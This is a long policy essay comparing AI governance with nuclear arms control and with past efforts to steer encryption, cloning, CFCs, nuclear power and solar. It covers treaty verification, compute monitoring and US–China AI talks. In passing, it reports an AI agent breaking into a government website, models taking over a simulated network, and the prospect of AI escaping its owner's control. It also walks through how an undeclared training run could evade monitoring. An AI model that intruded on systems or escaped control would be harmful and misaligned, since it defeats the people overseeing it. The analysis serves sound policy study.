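Later agreements worked where verification revealed fewer military secrets. Satellites were already photographing Soviet and American silos, so a treaty verified by satellite revealed little new. Under New START, covers on the warheads limited what inspectors could see. Most NPT members let inspectors into civilian power stations, which hold few military secrets.

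Iran complained at the 2026 review conference that the United States and Israel had attacked nuclear sites under safeguards. Whether or not inspections helped the attackers, a government that fears an attack will be less willing to show anyone where its nuclear plants are.

The trade-off may also explain some of China's reluctance. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. A small arsenal is also easier to destroy in a first strike, so China would risk more than its rivals by revealing where its weapons are.

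Lamberth and Scharre add that countries rarely give up a weapon with great military value. Nuclear arms control mostly respected that limit. It kept most countries from getting the bomb and reduced the largest arsenals, but it left every established nuclear power except South Africa with its weapons. (Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory in 1991.)

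Arms control also came late. Governments signed the NPT 23 years after the first nuclear test and SALT I after 27, and by 1968 six countries already had the bomb. No agreement has removed the knowledge of how to make one, and about two dozen countries without nuclear weapons keep some of the technical capacity to build them. Baruch's plan would have required one country to give up its bombs, whereas today it would require nine to do so.

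## Where the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails, and what survives

Some heads of AI companies want an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspection agency founded in 1957. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate in May 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating technology, according to the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. CyberScoop reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea soon after OpenAI proposed it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind cited the agency as an example when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025).

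The comparison with nuclear weapons can support either an international effort to slow AI or a national race to build it. The *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by hundreds of experts, put controlling AI on a level with preventing nuclear war, mainly to show how serious they thought the danger was. Some Americans want a new Manhattan Project, in which the government would lead the development of AI.

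### What researchers take from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She sorted them into four problem areas:

| Problem area | Nuclear history that researchers use | Example of a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | The discovery of fission and the first attempts at control | Secrecy rarely keeps rivals far behind |
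| International security and strategy | Deterrence and the arms race | Closely matched rivals are especially dangerous |
| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA, the NPT and arms treaties | Chips may be easier to monitor than software |
| Domestic safety regulation | Nuclear power stations and their regulators | Developers should have to show that risks stay below a set limit |

The work on domestic regulation is the most optimistic. One precedent is nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident, caps its liability, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. A similar law could help victims of an AI disaster whose damages the developer couldn't afford, although the cap would leave the public with part of the risk.

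Many studies of international institutions discuss an "IAEA for AI", but most stress that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and that the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement. Several propose combining functions from different bodies, such as the agencies for civil aviation and climate science.

Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It offers warnings from failed plans, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and supplies concepts such as deterrence. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. That would not require a treaty, but carrying out the threat could start a war.

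Hatz left out works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough detail. The 43 works she included therefore probably overrepresent researchers who find nuclear history useful, and they cannot show how many others reject the comparison.

### Where the technologies differ

The strongest critique of the comparison, published by AI Frontiers in June 2025, describes the nuclear nonproliferation system as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", which gives some countries access for energy and denies it to others that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something others can't get without them, and the critique argues that AI has no such ingredient.

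**Chips are a weaker bottleneck than enriched uranium.** Smuggling has already weakened American control of advanced chips, and China appears to be developing substitutes. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But he thought China was probably many years behind, so chips are still a bottleneck. According to the critique, export controls do buy time, and the policy question is how to use it. Chip controls can therefore support a temporary slowdown better than a permanent ban.

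**Software can be copied.** If someone steals 25 kg of uranium, inspectors can find the gap in the owner's accounts, but copying a model's weights leaves nothing missing. Inspectors can therefore count chips but not copies of a model, so a treaty has to prevent a dangerous model from being trained or stolen. Secrecy offers limited help. Hatz cites work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies undermined security even in the Manhattan Project. Ord argues that similar leaks would keep rivals close behind the leading AI developer and leave that developer very little time for safety work at the end.

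**AI is general-purpose.** Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in nearly every industry, and most are not weapons. A sensible treaty would therefore have to target particular capabilities or uses rather than ban AI altogether. Inspections would also be harder, because one data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an army at the same time.

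**AI has large economic benefits.** Most countries could go without nuclear weapons and be no poorer, but a country that gave up frontier AI might miss out on growth and better medicine, and its companies would lose a valuable product. Limits on AI therefore have to be narrower than limits on nuclear weapons, or treaty members have to share enough of the benefits to make restraint worthwhile.

**The dangerous threshold is unclear.** The IAEA can plan its inspections around 8 kg of plutonium, but nobody knows what amount of training compute or which test result marks the equivalent point for AI. According to the critique, a country's first bomb also changes its position at once, whereas AI usually becomes more valuable gradually. An AI treaty would need a stand-in for danger, such as a compute threshold, and a quick way to revise it.

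The missing threshold also makes it harder to persuade governments to act. The political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop in 2023 that nobody knew exactly what controls AI would need because nobody knew what it would do. The June 2025 critique also treated it as uncertain whether AI could help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. Some dangers remain uncertain, but AISI's tests have since shown that models can take over a simulated company network without human help when no security team is defending it.

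**Private companies lead AI development.** Governments ran the first nuclear programmes, whereas companies are competing to build the best AI and may give too little weight to national interests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) takes this point from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. A government therefore has to bind its companies through domestic law before it can keep an international promise. This obstacle is smaller than it seemed in 2023, since the US government got Anthropic to withdraw its best models within hours in June 2026.

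Together, these differences are a strong argument against copying the NPT, but a weaker one against international control in general. The critique concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though it calls the idea "ambiguous and unproven". Most people who want a halt are worried about that possibility.

Some of the alternatives in the critique also go beyond light regulation. It recommends standards and existing institutions, including the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA keeps new medicines off the market until their makers show that they are safe and effective, so a comparable AI agency would have more power than any American AI regulator has now.

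### The line between peaceful and dangerous uses

Röhrlich, who wrote a history of the IAEA, disputes the frequent criticism that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. Most nuclear proliferation crises involved disagreement about where the line was. Countries settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiations, and adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

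The IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched once it reaches 20%, though nothing in the material changes suddenly at that point. Negotiators working on AI could likewise agree on a threshold that doesn't mark a sudden change in the technology.

She also disputes the idea that Hiroshima convinced world leaders to act. They took over a decade to set up an international nuclear agency, and several people involved thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading. President Eisenhower proposed the agency partly to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the new world order in America's favour. This suggests that governments might create an AI agency for a mix of reasons, without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

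But nuclear negotiators could measure what they had agreed to limit, an advantage their AI counterparts lack. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can measure as reliably whether an AI model is dangerous. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

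Röhrlich is therefore right that an agreement is possible without a natural line. Negotiators would still have to define the line by something inspectors can measure, which for now mostly means chips and computing records.

### Access in return for restraint

The NPT offered help with nuclear energy to countries that gave up the bomb. In CyberScoop in 2023, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security proposed a similar bargain for AI. Countries that accepted controls on chips and training would get easier access to very capable models for peaceful work such as scientific research. The models would stay closed, so their owners could monitor use and refuse requests for help with biological weapons.

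Carl Robichaud doubted that countries needed such an offer. Nuclear power requires expensive plants and scarce expertise, which the IAEA helps poorer countries obtain, whereas companies already wanted to sell AI to everyone. That objection is weaker now because reliable access has become something a government can offer. Since June 2026, the US government has used its influence over who gets the newest models first, and for a time it cut foreigners off from Mythos and Fable altogether.

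The offer's value depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If the lag is six months, a country that refuses the offer can download a similar model six months later. Access might still be valuable to its security agencies, since an attacker with a newer model could exploit flaws in the meantime. But Scharre acknowledged that a single leak could end the arrangement, because the country would then not need permission.

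The bargain also has little to offer China, which builds its own frontier models. Trager told CyberScoop that he knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit a technology when they considered it very important to their security and had no military substitute for it. Scharre's proposal could therefore help bring smaller countries into an agreement, but the United States and China would need some other reason to sign.

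### Monitoring that gives warning

The two countries might agree to monitor each other's AI development without limiting it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026, War on the Rocks) examines such an agreement. Each country would have to declare any training run above a set amount of compute before starting it, and could then proceed under monitoring. Only undeclared runs above that threshold would break the agreement.

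Such an agreement would mainly prevent surprises. If racing endangers both countries, early warning could give each more confidence to hold back. It could also keep a country from starting an expensive emergency programme because of a false rumour about its rival.

Under Daley's scheme, national law would require AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records that would show any tampering. A technical secretariat run by both countries would receive specified reports on how operators used their chips. The secretariat would compare these reports with lists of chips and other evidence, and could request access to a site if something did not match.

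Each side would therefore see the other's declared runs and roughly how much computing they used, but not what the resulting models could do. A hidden cluster would produce no reports, and a developer might split one large run among several companies or countries so that no part crossed the threshold. As with any compute threshold, better algorithms or longer reasoning could also make a model dangerous without a run large enough to declare.

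Even accurate information could arrive too late. Suppose a company secretly begins a 90-day run on a monitored cluster, just after sending its monthly report. It files its next report on day 30. The secretariat needs three weeks to notice that the figures do not match, and the two governments spend six weeks arguing about access. Inspectors arrive on day 93, by which time the company has finished the model and copied it. Daley points out that such a system "provides information, not a warning". If chips reported continuously, the secretariat noticed within a week and inspectors had a right to enter ten days later, they would arrive on day 17, with 73 days left to stop the run.

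Faster and more detailed reports would also reveal more to rivals, who could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. The timing of a laboratory's reports might reveal how often it runs experiments, and a pattern of outages could show how reliable a country's data centres are. Rivals could also keep the data and extract more from it years later with better AI.

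These problems can reinforce one another. A country that fears spying will share less information, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, but the United States wanted seven. Scientists could not settle how much doubt each government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required such inspections.

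Daley's main remedy is a monitoring system that reveals only whether a country is complying and lets that country check what inspectors collected. Covers similarly hid warhead designs from New START inspectors. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited computing tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would withstand a determined government. National spy agencies could also combine the monitoring reports with satellite images and other sources, whatever the treaty's own inspectors did.

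The agreement would appeal most to a country that expected to fall behind. A country that thought its lead could become permanent would have little reason to give its rival advance notice. The United States' advantage in computing power, which some people want it to use to slow down safely, may also make American leaders less willing to accept monitoring. They would be more willing if they thought their lead was temporary, or that an uncontrolled race could harm the winner too.

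Monitoring for warning would test the records and inspections that a slowdown needs, and if the monitoring failed, neither country would have given up any AI development. But monitoring alone would not gain any time for safety research.

### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have only begun to take steps of this kind. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

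Later that month, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. The official accounts differ even on what to call the technology. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "super intelligence" incidents, using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government refers to "AI incidents".

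More seriously, the two governments have not publicly defined what counts as an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that their statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese government website, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia.

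Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nuclear history suggests that such sharing would have limits. Hatz cites political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Ding found that the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. The two governments could probably exchange general advice on testing AI fairly easily. Sharing a detailed test of whether a model would help someone with biological weapons would be much harder, since the test itself might contain dangerous information.

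After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is broader but vaguer than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. It could mean that an officer approves every target, or only that someone approves the start of a campaign. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

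Wider talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have moved slowly. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments left open whether it would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

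Many governments wanted more from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons than the talks produced. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries had asked for a draft treaty in 2027, and that a Peruvian diplomat proposed 2028 as a compromise. In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. But the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so a few can block an agreement. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, says the members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

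This is a discouraging precedent for a treaty on frontier models, because autonomous weapons are a much narrower subject and most countries support rules on them. But military powers want these weapons because they expect to control them. They might be more willing to restrict an AI system that could escape its owner's control.

None of these commitments limits which models a country may train, or how fast. They resemble confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of conflict through openness and communication instead of limits on weapons. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that such measures could come first. That order has a nuclear precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed SALT I.

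### Which lessons transfer

The lessons of nuclear verification apply mainly to AI hardware. A 2023 study by Mauricio Baker concludes that the problems of verifying an AI treaty might be no worse than those inspectors overcame in nuclear arms control, provided that verification focuses on chips and the methods are developed early. Scientists from many countries spent two decades working out how to detect nuclear tests, and negotiators later used their ideas in the 1996 test-ban treaty. Technical work on AI verification can therefore begin before governments agree on any limits, although researchers would have to do it much faster.

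Nuclear history also shows that a bargain between rivals can last when it serves both of them. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The NPT became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI agreement that permanently kept China six months behind would probably fail for the same reason the Baruch Plan did. The United States and China might find it easier to begin with a danger they share, such as criminals using AI to make biological weapons.

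The NPT's division between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them is a poorer model for AI. It was workable because most governments could do without the weapons. Few would accept permanent exclusion from a technology that might run much of their economy, so an AI agreement would have to give them access as well as protection.

Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered plans for international control of nuclear weapons that would normally have seemed naive. A severe AI incident might create a similar opening, and governments could use it better if they already had a draft agreement and tested inspection methods. The NPT had been in force for more than two decades when Iraq's secret programme exposed the gaps in its inspections, and inspectors could still destroy Iraq's equipment. Governments should not count on having that long to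 correct their mistakes with AI, because inspectors could not recover a dangerous model once someone had published its weights.

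## What other attempts to direct a technology by law show

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, so they are a poor test of the broader claim that governments cannot steer useful technologies. Governments have also tried to hold back encryption, human cloning, ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear power, and to speed up solar power.

A policy meant to direct a technology can delay its arrival, redirect people towards a different technology, or lead them to abandon it permanently. The determinist argument of Barnett and colleagues rules out only permanent abandonment, and only for technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages.

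### Encryption: a delay that ended

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the United States classed encryption products as munitions, and until 1983 every export needed its own licence.

Export controls on encryption had a modest aim. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) concluded that the government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their ability to listen in.

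Officials mainly controlled the length of the encryption key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export products with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possibilities. A personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005). A 56-bit key would have taken about 65,000 times as long.

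The export rules were awkward to apply to information. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. By June 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or sold encryption products (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History*). That September, the White House announced that it would drop almost all the export limits on retail products.

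Barnett and colleagues write that the American effort to control encryption collapsed within five years. That is roughly true of the Clipper Chip, a 1993 plan for encrypted telephones whose keys the government would hold, but the export controls on encryption were much older. Diffie and Landau call those controls "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption, even inside the United States. American computer companies typically made over half their sales abroad, and a separate domestic version was expensive, so many American customers also got the weaker encryption made for export.

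Without the controls, strong encryption would probably have become standard some years earlier. Nobody can say how many, because Diffie and Landau also blame technical difficulties and weak demand. The controls therefore achieved some of the delay officials wanted, but they also did lasting harm to security. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force some browsers and websites to fall back on the old export-grade keys, which many systems still supported.

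*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggests that controls on AI might by default resemble those on encryption, since both are algorithms that run on general-purpose hardware and have many legitimate uses. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) applies the comparison to open-weight models, which people can copy at almost no cost, and adds that experts can take their knowledge abroad. The comparison is much weaker for training a frontier model, because that takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and writing encryption software did not.

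### Cloning and gene editing: bans with few people eager to break them

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Governments moved quickly to stop anyone from cloning a baby. The Council of Europe opened a binding ban for signature in January 1998, and Britain passed its own law in 2001. The UN General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, by 84 votes to 34. The United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning, although some states ban it.

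There is still no verified case of a cloned human, but the bans on human cloning are only part of the reason. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to get two surviving babies. Few parents would accept those odds when they could use ordinary fertility treatment, so most clinics would probably have avoided cloning even without a law.

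Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways later generations inherit, is a harder test because it might prevent disease. Baylis and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did so anyway and announced the birth of twin girls in November 2018. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

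Without the bans and the hostility of other scientists, more clinics would probably have tried embryo editing by now. Demand is limited, though, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested instead. The restraint may be weakening. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised $30 million to research embryo editing.

### The ozone layer: a law that created its own substitutes

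Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroyed the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments later tightened the treaty to phase out CFCs almost completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and a fund helped poorer members convert their factories.

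According to the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, countries have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level around 2066. Air samples revealed some cheating, with new emissions of one banned CFC after 2012. Scientists traced these largely to eastern China and published the evidence, after which the emissions fell.

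Newman and colleagues (2009) modelled a world without the Montreal Protocol in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* If CFC production had grown by 3% a year, about two thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, because some governments would surely have acted before then. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

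When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, nobody had a good substitute for many uses of CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had mostly stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and the prospect of a treaty gave it a reason to start again. This weakens the determinist argument that the treaty worked because CFCs had substitutes. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

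The Montreal Protocol had another advantage that an AI treaty may lack. Cass Sunstein (2007) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that US officials expected the controls to cost their country $21 billion and to bring about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country joined. A government that gains from controls whatever its rivals do can adopt them without having to trust those rivals.

### Nuclear power: one technology, several national outcomes

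American regulators used licences and increasingly strict construction rules to make nuclear power safe. Italy went further and closed its plants after a referendum in 1987. France built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs and now gets about two thirds of its electricity from them, compared with just under a fifth in the United States.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* probably blames regulators too much when it says that safety oversight multiplied American nuclear construction costs by ten. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs, such as supervising workers. Some of those costs came from regulation and others from poor management. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the oil shock of 1973, so American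 companies would have cancelled some reactors under any rules.

Still, France shows that the slowdown was not inherent in the technology. AI Impacts estimates that countries that resisted nuclear power lost billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives, largely because coal pollutes the air.

The effect lasted partly because building fewer plants gave companies fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, which made the next plant harder to justify. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut the cost of a new plant by a roughly constant fraction.

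### Solar power and path dependence

Governments used the same process in the opposite direction for solar power. They wanted cleaner energy and more secure supplies, so they funded research and then subsidised demand. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. A German law of 2000 required grid operators to buy solar electricity at a fixed price for 20 years.

In *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020), Max Roser calculates that the price of solar modules fell by 99.6% between 1976 and 2019, or about 20% each time total installed capacity doubled. At that rate, a panel that costs $100 and has to fall to $20 to compete without subsidies would need just over seven doublings. If subsidies made capacity double every two years, this would take about 14 years. If capacity doubled only every six years without subsidies, because few people would pay the full price, it would take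 about 43.

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) found in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* that policies that enlarged the market played a key part in making solar power cheaper, by encouraging companies to do research and build bigger factories. Solar power would probably have become cheap eventually without these policies, since satellites and remote buildings needed it.

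Economists call this path dependence. Early events change which technology is cheap later, so the outcome depends on which one got ahead first. A government that subsidised solar panels in 2000 changed what a company with no interest in the climate would buy in 2020, and the subsidy could then end without anyone going back to the old technology.

Matthijs Maas suggests in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that neural networks, the basis of today's AI models, may have arrived decades late because early funding and hardware favoured programs built from explicit logical rules. But subsidies have the most influence while a technology is small, and companies already spend enormous sums on frontier models. Public money could do more for neglected work, such as tools for verifying compliance with a treaty or AI designs that are easier to control.

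### Which features frontier AI shares

| Technology | Producers | Visibility | Military value | Substitutes | Public support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Hundreds, in many countries | Low | High | Few | Low |
| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Few skilled laboratories | Low until a birth | Low | Fertility treatment, embryo testing | High |
| CFCs | A few large chemical companies | High, through air samples | Low | Few at first, then many | High |
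| Nuclear power | Few reactor builders | Very high | Some, through shared fuel technology | Coal, gas, hydropower | Varied by country |
| Solar power | Few at first, then many | High | Low | Fossil fuels | Mostly high |
| Frontier AI | About five leading developers, with others close behind | High for large data centres, low for copies and research | High | Older or narrower models, for some uses | Broad for safety rules, untested for costly limits |

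Frontier AI resembles CFCs during training, because there are few producers and they need large facilities. Once someone publishes the weights, it resembles encryption. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* similarly argues that governments find it much easier to prevent an innovation than to stop it from spreading. It adds that countries that flout international norms rarely attract innovators. That may be true of small states, but it gives little reason to be less concerned about China.

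AI's military value is the worst sign for efforts to steer it. None of the five cases involved governments permanently giving up something that would have given them a quick and decisive advantage over their rivals. The cases refute the claim that nobody can steer useful technologies, but they do not refute Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim.

Maas lists other conditions that helped restrain technologies in the past: a long and uncertain path with no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. AI has profitable products at every stage and several competing developers.

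Another difference, according to AI Impacts, is that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a policy that prevents most plants prevents most of the harm. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a policy as successful as the bans on gene editing would not be enough, because one person broke those bans.

### Restrained technologies are easy to forget

Anyone who judges the record from memory will probably underestimate how common restraint has been, because people remember the weapons that armies used better than the projects that nobody finished. Maas lists dozens of such projects, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet version of the internet. In England, inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

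But a list of abandoned projects can overstate how much restraint there was, since some of the projects were simply bad ideas. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a view that petrol cars were more masculine, but the heavy, slow-charging batteries of the time seem a better explanation. Maas has compiled a longer list of possible cases of restraint, with a subjective rating of how strong each one was.

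AI Impacts tries to deal with this problem by being stricter about what counts. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Besides nuclear power, it has investigated two cases:

- Geoengineering, in this case spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century and cost perhaps a thousandth of that. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even small experiments.
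- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards rarely allow them. A board gets the blame if a volunteer dies, but little credit for the lives that a faster vaccine saves.

These sums are large, but most of the money would have gone to the public. A vaccine company would have earned little extra by finishing a month earlier. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The doubt matters for AI because a company that builds a better model can keep much of the gain. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases that AI Impacts has yet to investigate.

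### When people believe that a technology is inevitable

Believing that a technology cannot be restrained can help make that true. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that confident forecasts about AI depend less on technical knowledge than on assumptions about how history works. Such assumptions have a poor record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams assumed that thought would grow as coal output had, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Sceptics have been wrong too. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis expected internet use in the United States to level off at about 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%.

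Fisher and Severini worry that people who think human-level AI is inevitable have every reason to build it first. If it does become inevitable, they write, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Their doubts about AI's potential are less convincing now that AI has advanced so far, but this argument does not depend on those doubts. It applies best to a race that each side would leave if it expected the other to leave too, and is weaker where a rival would race regardless.

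### How long the effects last

A delay usually lasts only as long as somebody enforces it. American encryption controls held while American companies dominated the market, but failed once foreign products became good enough. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the industry's warnings about lost growth abroad also determined the outcome of the government's plans to hold copies of keys. AI companies, which have far more to lose, would put the same pressure on a limit on frontier AI every year.

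The American slowdown in nuclear power has lasted for half a century because it also stopped the industry from learning. Limits on AI releases probably would not have this effect, because a company can keep improving a model it never sells. Progress might even speed up when a limit ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for technologies that caught up quickly after an outside event paused them. AI could be especially prone to catching up this way if chips and research ideas kept accumulating during a pause.

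Redirection lasts longer because people stop wanting what they gave up. Hardly anyone would go back to CFCs now, so the Montreal Protocol has come closest to ending a technology's use permanently. The ban on human cloning has held for almost 30 years, but there has never been a cheap and safe way to clone a person.

The AI equivalent of a good CFC substitute would be a safer but still competitive way to build powerful models. If researchers found one during a slowdown, companies would have a reason to keep using it after the slowdown ended. Otherwise, governments would have to keep enforcing the limit or let the race resume.
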